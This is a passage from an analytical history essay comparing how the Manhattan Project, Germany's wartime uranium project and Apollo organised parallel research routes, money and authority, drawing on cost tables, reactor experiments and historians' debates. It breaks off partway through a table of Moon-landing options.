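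The delay was partly the authority's fault. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, another Energy Department history, notes that Roosevelt had ordered the Navy excluded from deliberations on the bomb, and that Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research when Oppenheimer wrote to him. Better contact could have brought S-50 into service a year earlier, but only if someone had thought to use it as a feeder. The 1943 reviewers had Abelson's results and did not suggest it. On balance, the episode is equally good evidence for letting some outsiders keep their funding and for having someone who can put their work to use, but poor evidence for keeping the outsiders and that person apart.

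### The switch from the gun to implosion

Los Alamos, which opened in the spring of 1943, also pursued more than one design. The simplest was a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough to explode. The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of conventional explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. The gun drew on long experience with artillery, so the laboratory gave it priority and left implosion to a small group under Seth Neddermeyer. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to be ready during the war.

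Implosion gained support in late 1943, after the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a faster version would need less plutonium and could tolerate more impurities. The method remained a backup until the following spring, when Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. This plutonium fissioned spontaneously, without being struck by a neutron, at five times the rate of earlier samples from a particle accelerator at Berkeley.

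The plutonium gun would not work because of plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 stays in a reactor long enough to absorb another neutron. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons, which would start the chain reaction while the two pieces in the gun were still coming together. The bomb would melt or fizzle before it could explode fully. The project's leaders abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944, which left implosion as the only way to use Hanford's plutonium in the war.

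Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised Los Alamos around implosion. He created one division to design the device and another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to develop the explosives. Groves and Conant moved scientists in from Chicago and Oak Ridge, hired machinists and brought in enlisted soldiers with technical training. In case the measurements were wrong, Oppenheimer told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart the abandoned work without losing more than another month. The explosives had to compress the plutonium almost perfectly evenly, which nobody had done before. The laboratory settled on a design in early 1945 and tested it on 16 July.

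A single leadership made this switch much easier, because it could reassign hundreds of people without first persuading a rival organisation to give up its design. But the project also had to learn about the problem in time. The decisive samples came from a small reactor at Oak Ridge that started up in November 1943. Compton had seen no need for it once the main plant was going to Hanford, but DuPont insisted on a trial version. Without that reactor, Los Alamos might not have discovered the problem until Hanford's plutonium arrived in February 1945, about ten months later than it did. Groves's willingness to skip pilot plants may have saved time at Oak Ridge's enrichment plants, but skipping the trial reactor would have been a disaster.

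### What the redundancy cost and what it bought

The table's figures come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and cover spending through 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Site or item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants and services | 1,188 | 63% |
| – of which K-25 | 512 | 27% |
| – of which Y-12 | 478 | 25% |
| – of which S-50 | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
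| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | **100%** |

The total is lower than Gosling's $2.2 billion, which probably includes spending from 1946. According to monthly accounts from the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, cumulative spending reached $1.91 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.19 billion a year later. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944.

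In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of the money was spent on producing bomb material, and that nearly three-quarters of the total paid for plant rather than running costs. Comparing the parallel routes was therefore far more expensive than comparing Nelson's prototypes, because Groves had to build most of a factory to find out whether it worked.

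Labour followed a similar pattern. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses a formerly secret personnel report to put peak employment at 125,310 in June 1944. He estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, a total far above the peak because turnover was high. Popp and colleagues report that construction employment peaked at roughly 20,000 each at Y-12 and K-25. At Hanford, DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand workers.

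The share of the project's $1.89 billion that went to redundancy depends on which route counts as the spare. Without plutonium, the project would have saved the $390 million spent on Hanford and the $27 million spent on the Oak Ridge laboratories that housed the trial reactor. Without enriched uranium, it would have saved about $1 billion on K-25, Y-12 and S-50, and some of the cost of the town and power supply around them. The project built the heavy-water plants only in case graphite turned out to be a poor moderator, and it never used the heavy water on a large scale.

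The first plutonium implosion device exploded three weeks before the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima, so in hindsight a program with no enrichment plants might have had a bomb just as soon for about half the money. By the end of 1945, Hanford could make enough plutonium for another bomb roughly every ten days, while Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for three or four bombs in total.

In the summer of 1944, implosion seemed unlikely to work, but uranium had a bomb design that did. Los Alamos was so confident in this gun design that it didn't test the complete weapon before using it. The two routes were also a good hedge because they had different weaknesses. Uranium was hard to produce but easy to detonate, and plutonium was the reverse. The three enrichment plants were a weaker hedge because they had more in common, including the need for uranium hexafluoride or a similar compound.

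The Manhattan Project's cost was modest compared with the stakes. Wellerstein notes that it came to a little under 1% of US spending on the war. Allied leaders feared that Germany might get a bomb first, and a government under less pressure could reasonably have refused to pay for both routes.

### Testing Lenfle's analysis

Lenfle argues that economists have taken too narrow a lesson from the project. Nelson and later writers treated parallel development mainly as a way to keep several options open until one proves best. In Lenfle's account, the routes were competitors or backups until the crisis of mid-1944 forced the leaders to combine the enrichment plants, add thermal diffusion and shift Los Alamos from the gun design to implosion. He concludes that parallel work is valuable partly because managers can rearrange the options as they learn, instead of only eliminating them.

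The main idea holds up well, but the dates fit it less neatly. Y-12 acquired a second stage in March 1943, and the decision to use K-25 as its feeder came late that summer, almost a year before the crisis that Lenfle treats as the turning point. Groves seems to have discovered the value of combination gradually, as one plant after another fell short of its target.

Lenfle also recognises that the plants could be combined only because they all made the same substance at different levels of enrichment. K-25 or Y-12 could use the uranium from S-50 with little change to any of the plants. Uranium and plutonium bombs could not be combined this way, and neither could the gun and implosion designs. Leaders could move people and money between those routes, but they had to either finish each route or abandon it. Many technologies are more like the bomb designs than the enrichment plants, so the lesson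 about combining rival routes applies less widely than the lesson about shifting resources.

He calls a powerful central management indispensable. The project's history partly supports this. In the summer of 1942 it had much the same scientists and methods but no one to settle disputes, and decisions came faster once Groves took over. However, the budget grew enormously in the same months, so management may not explain all of the change. Independent organisations might have agreed to exchange partly enriched uranium if they had known about one another's work, but the government's secrecy rules made that difficult. Groves's authority therefore served partly to overcome a barrier that secrecy had created.

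A single success can't show how often running several routes at once works, and this one had extraordinary backing. Lenfle accepts that resources were almost unlimited but doesn't think this limits his findings, because other projects face the same kind of uncertainty. Lenfle and Loch are more cautious in a later paper, *Has Megaproject management lost its way?* They still think some methods of the period would improve large projects today, but say some of its successes may not be repeatable, because projects that served national priorities then had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

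Money may be the more serious limit. Even the Manhattan Project ran short of workers. In the summer of 1943, DuPont suspended construction of Hanford's chemical plants, partly for lack of labour, and concentrated on the first reactor. But Groves never had to close one large enrichment plant to pay for the other. At the start of 1944, K-25 had no usable barrier and Y-12's first racetrack had broken down. If his budget had been fixed, he might have had to choose between them then, with little idea which would work.

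## Did division cost Germany a reactor or a bomb?

German physicists had far less money and far fewer people to divide than Groves did. Their wartime budget was about 10 million marks, 0.5% of what Germany spent on the V-2 rocket. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, count fewer than a hundred staff, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. Splitting up such a small effort could still have done harm, but how much depends on whether the goal was a first working reactor, which needed a few tons of scarce material, or a bomb, which needed industrial-scale production.

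### Who controlled the uranium?

Two German offices started uranium programs in April 1939 without knowing about each other. Physicists at Göttingen wrote to the education ministry, and Abraham Esau, who ran physics for the Reich Research Council, called a conference and began collecting uranium. Meanwhile the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the War Office about the prospect of a very powerful explosive. His letter reached Erich Schumann, the Army Ordnance Office's head of research, who passed the matter to Diebner. *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), a survey of about 90 early reactor experiments in six countries, describes how the Army ended this duplication within days of the outbreak of war by ordering Esau's bureau to stop uranium research and taking its uranium oxide.

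The Army could therefore stop a rival, but it did not use that power on its own researchers. In January 1940 it took over much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and made Diebner acting director. The staff thought him a mediocre scientist, so the Army brought in Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate at Leipzig, as an adviser. Heisenberg guided reactor experiments in Leipzig and Berlin, while Diebner built a separate group at Gottow, an Army test site south of Berlin. Other institutes largely chose their own problems. A physicist in the Vienna group recalled that they could work on anything as long as they measured nuclear data.

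Secrecy divided the groups further. Early in 1940 the Army told them to keep their results secret even from one another, and it decided which reports to pass on. Popp and de Klerk also describe mistrust between supporters and opponents of the Nazis, which discouraged people from criticising the plan.

In December 1941, as the German advance on Moscow was failing, Schumann told the institutes that uranium work could continue only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. The Army reviewed the project in February 1942 and handed it back to the Reich Research Council, which put Esau in charge again. Heisenberg took over the Berlin institute, and Diebner carried on at Gottow. Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist, replaced Esau in January 1944 after insisting on absolute control over the money. Yet he let the two reactor groups work separately until almost the end of the war.

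So Germany's uranium project was fragmented partly by choice. Schumann and later Gerlach probably had enough formal power to combine the materials, but neither did. Their superiors gave them little reason to try. Emil Leeb, who headed the Army Ordnance Office from April 1940, gave the project only a few lines in his memoirs and left it out of his list of the office's wartime achievements.

### What the reactor experiments showed

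The Germans tested their reactor designs on piles too small to sustain a chain reaction. They put a neutron source in the middle and counted the neutrons that came out at the surface. Uranium absorbs neutrons as well as producing them, and fewer neutrons came out of the early piles than the source supplied. The table lists the main experiments, with most figures from Reed's survey.

| Experiment | Uranium | Moderator | Result |
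|---|---|---|---|
| First Berlin piles, from December 1940 | Up to 6.8 tons of oxide, in layers | Paraffin | No sign of a chain reaction |
| L-IV, Leipzig, May 1942 | 570 to 750 kg of metal powder (accounts differ), in shells | 140 kg of heavy water | About 1% more neutrons than the source supplied |
| G-I, Gottow, summer 1942 | 25 tons of oxide, in 6,802 small cells | Over 4 tons of paraffin | No increase |
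| G-II, Gottow | 108 metal cubes, 230 kg | About 200 kg of frozen heavy water | Better than any earlier pile |
| G-III, Gottow | 240 metal cubes, 560 kg | 590 kg of heavy water | 6% more neutrons than the source supplied |
| B-VI, Berlin, 1944 | 0.9 to 2.1 tons of metal plates | 1.5 tons of heavy water | Best with 18 cm between plates |
| B-VII, Berlin, late 1944 | 1.25 tons of metal plates | 1.5 tons of heavy water, with graphite around it | Better than any earlier pile |
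| B-VIII, Haigerloch, spring 1945 | 664 metal cubes, about 1.5 tons | 1.5 tons of heavy water, with graphite around it | Closest to criticality |

L-IV was the first German pile to give out more neutrons than it received. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, who had built it with his wife and a technician, concluded that a larger version would sustain a chain reaction, and estimated that it would need about 5 tons of heavy water and 10 tons of solid uranium. On 23 June a hydrogen explosion destroyed the pile, and the two men barely escaped. Popp and colleagues point out that Fermi's group in Chicago got its first positive result at about the same time. But Fermi's pile contained about 32 tons of graphite, and six months later he had more than ten times as much.

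Diebner's cubes were an improvement on plates. Uranium-238 captures many neutrons as they slow down, so a good design gets them out of the uranium while they are still fast and lets them slow down in the moderator. A neutron travelling sideways through a wide plate stays in the uranium too long, but a cube has moderator on every side. Fermi was spreading his uranium through the moderator in lumps for the same reason. Heisenberg preferred plates because they made the calculations easier, according to Popp and de Klerk. He used them for B-VI and B-VII even though Diebner's cubes had already done better, and switched to cubes only for the last experiment.

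This part of the rivalry both helped and harmed the German program. Diebner could test cubes because he had his own laboratory and uranium. If Heisenberg had controlled all of Germany's material from 1940, quite possibly nobody would have tried cubes. The harm came afterwards, when no one used his results to stop work on the weaker design.

Heisenberg's authority carried another risk. He believed that a reactor would settle by itself at a safe temperature of about 800°C, so the German piles had no control rods. At Haigerloch, the only safeguard was a block of neutron-absorbing cadmium that the team could throw in if the reaction ran out of control. Popp and de Klerk think his reputation kept colleagues from questioning the mistake. Putting him in charge of the whole program would not have corrected it.

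### Would pooling have produced a working reactor?

Koeth and Hiebert base their case for pooling on the number of cubes. Simulations suggested that B-VIII, which had 664, might have worked with 50% more, or 996. Adding the 400 or so that Diebner's group had used would have brought the total to about 1,064, slightly more than enough.

Reed replied that Fermi's first pile held much more uranium, but that pile used graphite, so a fairer comparison is CP-3, the first American heavy-water reactor, which started up in May 1944. According to Reed's survey, CP-3 contained 2.8 tons of uranium, only slightly more than the 2.5 tons in all the German cubes, but it had over 6 tons of heavy water, about four times as much as B-VIII. CP-3 was a working research reactor and was probably larger than the minimum working size, but the comparison suggests that Germany's shortage of heavy water was worse than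 its shortage of uranium.

The layout of B-VIII supports the same conclusion. Neutrons need to travel through about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down fully, but its cubes were only 5 to 8 centimetres apart. The tank was already full, so adding 400 more cubes would have pushed them closer together and displaced some heavy water. Reed reports an estimate that the whole assembly had to be 50% larger, which would have required a new tank and about 2.2 tons of heavy water.

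Diebner had used about 590 kilograms of heavy water in G-III. If that was still separate from Heisenberg's 1.5 tons in 1945, together they would have had about 2.1 tons, almost enough. If some of it had already gone into the Berlin piles, they would have had less to pool. More was hard to get because the only large plant was in occupied Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly interrupted production. *An Early History of Heavy Water* describes how price and patent disputes with the chemical company I. G. Farben delayed a plant in Germany.

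Recent simulations make the reactor look closer to success than it did at the time. The wartime measurement put the multiplication factor k at 0.85, and Italian engineers calculated nearly the same value in 2009. Park (2022), in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg’s B-VIII Reactor*, argued that the Italian study had led to a mistaken consensus. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, calculate 0.952. In a pile below criticality, each source neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is about 7 if k is 0.85 and about 21 if it is 0.952. The simulations may assume purer materials than Heisenberg had, but if the higher figure is right, the pile needed much less improvement to reach criticality.

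Koeth and Hiebert are probably right that pooling would have brought Germany significantly closer to a reactor. If the two groups had agreed on cubes after G-III, ordered a larger tank and shared their heavy water, they might just have reached criticality in 1944 or early 1945. Their chances would have been much worse in 1942. The Norwegian plant made only 10 kilograms of heavy water a month at first and 180 at best. Even at the higher rate, it would have needed about a year to produce 2.2 tons. Until then the whole stock was below the threshold, so dividing it made little difference.

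### A pile made of dry ice

There may have been an earlier chance that did not need heavy water. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tons of frozen carbon dioxide from I. G. Farben to use as a moderator. Carbon and oxygen absorb few neutrons, and the cold helped slow the neutrons further, so that they caused fission more readily. Harteck asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could spare. They sent 185 kilograms of uranium oxide, which was far too little, and the dry ice soon evaporated.

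Popp and de Klerk cite a recent calculation that 12 to 20 tons of uranium oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction, depending on the arrangement. Germany probably did not have that much ready in the spring of 1940, since the Berlin piles the following winter used only 6.8 tons. But by the summer of 1942, Diebner had put 25 tons into G-I, according to Reed's survey. (Popp and colleagues, who include Reed, give 6.8 tons as the most in any German pile, which contradicts the survey's figure.) G-I used paraffin, and Heisenberg had already concluded from the Berlin piles that paraffin would not work.

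If the calculation and the 25-ton figure are right, a manager who moved that oxide to Hamburg for a second dry-ice experiment might have produced the world's first chain reaction, a few months before Fermi. This case shows the harm done by division better than the cubes at Haigerloch do, because the material existed and went into a pile that could not succeed. It is also more speculative, since nobody tested the design with enough uranium.

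The project was short of uranium partly because the government gave it so little. Popp and de Klerk report that Germany shipped home 370 tons of uranium oxide from Belgium during the war and that the research program used none of it. "None" may be slightly too strong, because Reed describes an early Berlin pile with about two tons of a uranium compound from the same Belgian firm. Most of the stock still went unused, and sharing the uranium the laboratories already had would not have changed that.

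A barely critical reactor would not have led quickly to a bomb either. CP-3 ran at about 300 kilowatts, and at that power it would have taken more than 70 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. A dry-ice pile could not have run at high power for long. A chain reaction might have won the project more support, as Heisenberg's colleague Karl Wirtz believed, but the Germans would still have needed a reactor hundreds of times more powerful than CP-3 to make a bomb within months.

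### The graphite measurement

Writers often say that one bad experiment made Germany miss a much easier route to a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it would not work as a moderator. Heisenberg later blamed air between Bothe's graphite blocks, and other writers have blamed Bothe for overlooking boron. Reed, in a 2020 survey, also calls the result an error that forced Germany to rely on heavy water. A few months after Bothe's measurement, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found boron in the same kind of graphite, which could be read as evidence that a united program would have caught the mistake and built a graphite reactor.

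Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, show that this is mostly wrong. They went back to the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Bothe had measured how far neutrons spread through a ball of graphite before something absorbed them, a distance L called the diffusion length. He then worked out the absorption from the formula

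σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The result σₐ is a cross-section, the effective target area that each atom presents to a neutron. Its unit here is the millibarn, and a good moderator has a low value.

Bothe measured a neutron absorption cross-section of 9.2 millibarns for his graphite. After allowing for the impurities he could find, he estimated 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for pure carbon. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the Uranverein, had calculated that a pile could multiply neutrons only if the moderator's cross-section was below 7.8 millibarns, so carbon looked marginal at best.

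Bothe's distance measurement was sound. His main mistake was to use 4 barns for carbon's scattering cross-section, when the modern value is 4.93. Calculating absorption involves dividing by this number, so his answer was about a fifth too high. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value. With the modern one, the absorption cross-section comes out at 7.7 millibarns for Bothe's graphite and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Air gaps cannot explain much of the difference, because even 1% of air would have added about 10 millibarns.

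With the correction, carbon is a suitable moderator, but the German graphite was still too impure, with about seven atoms of boron per million. The American samples that Park and colleagues examined range from 4.1 to 5.5 millibarns on the same basis. German industry had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940. Manufacturers later turned to less pure coke from coal, which the steel industry also badly needed.

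Poor communication did keep Bothe from understanding his own result. He had burned some graphite to look for impurities in the ash, without realising that much of the boron escaped as vapour. He apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's figures and a better scattering value, he could have put pure carbon's neutron absorption at 5.0 millibarns, almost exactly the value the Americans were using.

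The Army, however, did know about the boron. It acknowledged the contamination in its February 1942 review but still rejected graphite because it saw no practical way to make a purer kind. The Göttingen group had tried and failed to drive boron out with an electric current. A united program would have had better physics, but it would most likely still have lacked purer graphite.

American scientists nearly gave up on graphite too. Fermi's team was puzzled by missing boron in the same month as Bothe, and Szilard thought other moderators looked more promising. Graphite's prospects improved in 1942, when physicists found that a small Pennsylvania company was making unusually pure graphite from local petroleum coke. They then obtained the highest wartime priority for the work, which let them take over a much larger manufacturer's production within a week. Organisation helped the Americans, but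 only because they had the right raw material.

Popp and colleagues now call Germany's choice of heavy water over graphite correct, having accepted the findings of Park and colleagues in 2026. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk had argued that rejecting graphite was unjustified and delayed the German program by two years. They relied partly on a 1947 letter in which a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think the manager may have meant a later heat treatment, which removed other impurities but not boron. Popp and colleagues also date the choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's famous experiment, which suggests that his result confirmed a preference the Army already had.

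### Could Germany have built a bomb?

Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb. German researchers gave up on thermal diffusion in the autumn of 1941, after it separated uranium much less well than they expected. They then turned to centrifuges, but shortages and air raids slowed the work. Beams, the American centrifuge pioneer, judged after the war that by 1945 the Germans were still far behind where his own project had been at the end of 1943.

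Electricity would have been another problem. By the end of the war, the Oak Ridge plants used close to 1% of American electricity, or about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The same amount would have been about 3% of Germany's output in 1943, and the huge site would have been an easy target for Allied bombers. Better cooperation among a few dozen physicists could not have overcome such obstacles.

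The answer is less clear for plutonium. In June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published evidence that uranium in a reactor would turn into a long-lived new element, number 94. Nuclear theory suggested that this element would fission like uranium-235. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had started a coordinated, aggressive program by about mid-1940 and had no major delays. They give such a program a very low chance of success.

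Their cost comparison supports the view that money alone did not rule out a German bomb. They estimate that spending a mark burdened the German economy about as much as spending a dollar burdened the American one. By that measure, a program the size of Hanford and Los Alamos would have cost about 460 million marks, which is 46 times the German nuclear budget but less than a quarter of the 2 billion marks spent on the V-2. Popp and de Klerk's earlier figure of about 100 million marks for the first bombs is too optimistic. It seems to come from dividing the cost of the American plants by the 36 bombs they could make in a year, but a thirty-sixth of a reactor complex could not be expected to produce one bomb.

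Materials and skills were scarcer than money. Popp and colleagues put German wartime production of uranium metal at 13.7 tons, while the trial reactor at Oak Ridge alone held about 100 tons. Seaborg's team had made the first plutonium using a cyclotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Germany had no suitable cyclotron until Bothe finished one in 1944. The Germans would also have had to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in caves to protect the work from air raids.

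Even the four-year timetable looks optimistic. It allows for a bomb in mid-1944, but the Allies took more than five years to get from their first sound design for a bomb, in March 1940, to a test. The Germans would have had to finish faster, with less money and under bombardment.

### What prevented an early start

The March 1940 design came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham. Without being asked, and apparently in only a few days, they wrote a short memorandum explaining how nearly pure uranium-235 could explode, using fast neutrons and no moderator. They badly underestimated how much uranium it would take, but the physics was right, and the memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee.

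Popp and colleagues regard the lack of a German equivalent as the greatest obstacle. Heisenberg's 42-page report on reactors gave about half a page to an explosive, which he described as a kind of runaway reactor. Neither the Army nor any minister asked for more. Without an estimate of how a bomb would work or how large it had to be, officials had no basis for a big investment.

The news about element 94 had just as little effect. The Army's February 1942 review praised the element's promise in the introduction and conclusion, but the technical chapters, which drew on about 140 secret reports, described no work on it. The Ordnance Office had also changed leaders at the critical moment. General Karl Becker, who had brought the project into the office, was a trained chemist with a strong interest in research. He killed himself in April 1940 during a scandal over ammunition supplies, and his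 successor, Leeb, was a career soldier with no scientific background. Germany defeated France a few weeks later, which made a new weapon seem unnecessary.

Fragmentation does not explain this failure well. A few days of theoretical work did not require a minimum stock of scarce material, and having more than twenty separate institutes should have given an unpopular idea more chances. In August 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a physicist at a private laboratory outside the Uranverein, did take up the idea and described a reactor for making plutonium, but nothing came of it. A central authority might have ordered the missing work, but only if someone in charge already thought a bomb was worth investigating.

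### Did Germany try to build a bomb?

Historians disagree about whether any of this amounted to a bomb program. Mark Walker, the best-known scholar of the subject, studied the project's secret reports after their declassification. He argues that the answer depends on what it means to "try" to build a bomb. In the passage that Popp and colleagues quote, he says that the Nazi state did not try, if trying meant a huge industrial effort, but that the scientists did, if it meant working as hard as they could with what they had.

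Popp and colleagues accept Walker's first statement and reject the second. They argue that scientists who were doing their best would have calculated how much uranium a bomb needed, looked into fast neutrons and pressed for cyclotrons. Instead, many published widely on other subjects. Heisenberg edited a book on cosmic rays and wrote a series of papers on elementary particles.

The clearest test came in June 1942, when Heisenberg and other scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and senior military officers. Heisenberg explained the military uses of fission but said Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker for a large reactor in Berlin. He also offered to build cyclotrons at least as big as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, saying Germany lacked the experience. Popp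 and de Klerk call this answer nonsensical, because one of Bothe's colleagues had trained on a cyclotron at Berkeley and just got one running in occupied Paris.

Speer concluded that there would be no atomic bomb during the war and, according to Popp and colleagues, started the V-2 program only after that. So in 1942 Germany had someone with the power to concentrate resources on a weapon, and he chose the rocket. Walker (2024), in *Selling Uranium*, also concludes that the project's 1942 review showed Germany could not build a bomb in time to affect the war.

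Popp and de Klerk went further in 2023, arguing that Heisenberg and the Army deliberately avoided any success that might have led Nazi leaders to demand a bomb. Heisenberg did say after the war that his group had feared such a demand, and he admitted opposing a larger version of Harteck's dry-ice experiment. If Popp and de Klerk are right, some of the apparent disorganisation was intentional, and a stronger central authority run by the same people would have achieved no more.

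Popp and de Klerk acknowledge that they cannot prove this theory, because no internal Army Ordnance documents survive. It relies heavily on what the scientists said later, when they had good reason to distance themselves from Hitler. In his 2020 survey, Reed called the scientists' claim to have held back on moral grounds self-serving. Popp, de Klerk and Reed leave the scientists' motives open in their joint 2026 paper.

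In a review of Mark Walker's latest book, *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Reed (2025) takes a middle position. He writes that politics, ideology and personal hostility ruined a program that could have been technically more successful, but that a bomb was always a remote prospect. He also rejects Walker's claim that nobody in Britain or the United States understood bomb physics much better than the Germans did in mid-1942, since Frisch and Peierls and the later committees had already analysed it in detail.

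Walker's definition of trying is too broad for a comparison with the Manhattan Project. German scientists worked on reactors, and some hoped or feared that reactors would eventually lead to explosives, but nobody organised the steps from a reactor to a weapon. Division may therefore have delayed a reactor, but there is little reason to think it kept Germany from building a bomb.

### What the Allies believed

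Allied scientists had trained with many of these physicists and expected much more of them. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist on the Manhattan Project, warned that Germany might build a 100-megawatt reactor and have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. Six bombs would need about 36 kilograms of plutonium, which such a reactor would take some 16 months to make, so the Germans would have had to start it by the summer of 1941. Heisenberg had only small experiments then, but nobody on the Allied side could rule out that Germany had started such a reactor.

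There were signs that the threat was smaller. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed these journals in the early years and found no evidence of a crash program. In March 1944 Oppenheimer noticed a German paper on the natural breakdown of uranium. Taken at face value, it suggested that the Germans were far behind, but he warned an Army security officer that it might be a deception. Popp and colleagues doubt that the Americans ever studied the German journals systematically.

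Groves set up an intelligence mission, Alsos, in 1943. Its soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Italy and then France. In late November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where they seized the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg. The papers listed the addresses of the main uranium institutes and named Gerlach as the head of the program. The mission captured Diebner's laboratory, by then in central Germany, on 12 April 1945 and reached Haigerloch on 23 April. It took the reactor apart the next day and later dug up 659 of the uranium cubes from a nearby field. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no meaningful bomb program.

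This came too late to affect the American effort much. Preston (2017) notes that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. In Reed's summary, Walker mainly argues that the German project mattered because fear of it drove the Allies to build a bomb, not because of anything German scientists achieved. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 so much money and work had gone into the Manhattan Project that stopping was out of the question, and after Germany's surrender the United States was still at war with Japan. Los Alamos tested its plutonium bomb twelve weeks after Alsos reached Haigerloch.

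## How unified was Apollo?

NASA's leaders used their authority over Apollo far more than Schumann or Gerlach used theirs over Germany's reactor groups. Smithsonian magazine calls the agency a "centralized, top-down system", a fair description of how it pursued its goal, divided its money and made the parts fit together. But private companies did most of the detailed design and construction, and NASA's own centres could resist headquarters for months.

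### Who controlled the money?

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the program's cost from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Rockets accounted for 36% of this, spacecraft for 31%, and ground facilities, salaries and overhead for 20%. The rest went to development and operations. Many accounts give a total of about $20 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, explains that this lower figure leaves out buildings and NASA's own staff.

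In its most expensive year, Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of national output, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The Manhattan Project also peaked at 0.4% of output. Adjusted for inflation, it cost less than a quarter as much as Apollo in total, partly because it lasted five years rather than 14.

NASA's administrator, James Webb, could not guarantee this money, because Congress voted on it every year. He tried to get a long-term commitment but had little success. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history, describes how he raised the early cost estimates as far as he could, so that NASA could still finish if Congress approved less than it requested. Congress did approve less in the second half of the decade, but by then most of the hardware was well advanced. Spending had peaked in 1966, three years before the landing.

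Apollo's managers did not control all of NASA's budget either. Brainerd Holmes, who ran the Office of Manned Space Flight, wanted to put almost all of it into the Moon landing. Webb also wanted to fund weather satellites, communications satellites and deep-space probes. Kennedy sided with Webb, and Holmes left in mid-1963. Even so, about three-fifths of NASA's spending over the period went to Apollo and closely related programs.

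### Centres and contractors

Three NASA centres divided the work. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, under the German-born engineer Wernher von Braun, was responsible for the rocket. The Manned Spacecraft Center near Houston, under Robert Gilruth, managed the spacecraft, the astronauts and mission control. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled and launched the complete vehicle. Marshall and Houston each supervised a set of contractors.

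| Part | NASA centre | Main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V first stage | Marshall | Boeing |
| Saturn V second stage | Marshall | North American Aviation |
| Saturn V third stage | Marshall | Douglas |
| Saturn V main engines | Marshall | Rocketdyne, a division of North American |
| Saturn V instruments | Marshall | IBM |
| Command and service modules | Houston | North American Aviation |
| Lunar module | Houston | Grumman |
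| Spacecraft guidance | Houston | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |

NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. The number of contractor employees rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, and the agency spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts.

Once NASA had awarded a contract, nobody else built the same part, which avoided duplication but made NASA dependent on companies it could not quickly replace. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, von Braun's engineers so distrusted North American's work on the Saturn V's second stage that they took apart every stage the company delivered and examined every piece, which almost stopped production. Webb told them to trust American industry. At a meeting about the dispute, one engineer showed Webb a rag and said they were finding such things inside the stages. They compromised on a rule that NASA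 would spend 10% of its funding on keeping enough in-house expertise to check its contractors.

### Three ways to reach the Moon

When Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, NASA had not decided how to get there. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three main options.

| Option | Plan | Main supporters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ascent | A giant new rocket, Nova, sends one large spacecraft to the surface and back | Webb, at first | Nova would take too long to develop |
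| Earth orbit rendezvous | Several Saturn launches carry up the parts or fuel for the same large spacecraft | Marshall | Every launch has to succeed, and the landing craft is still huge |
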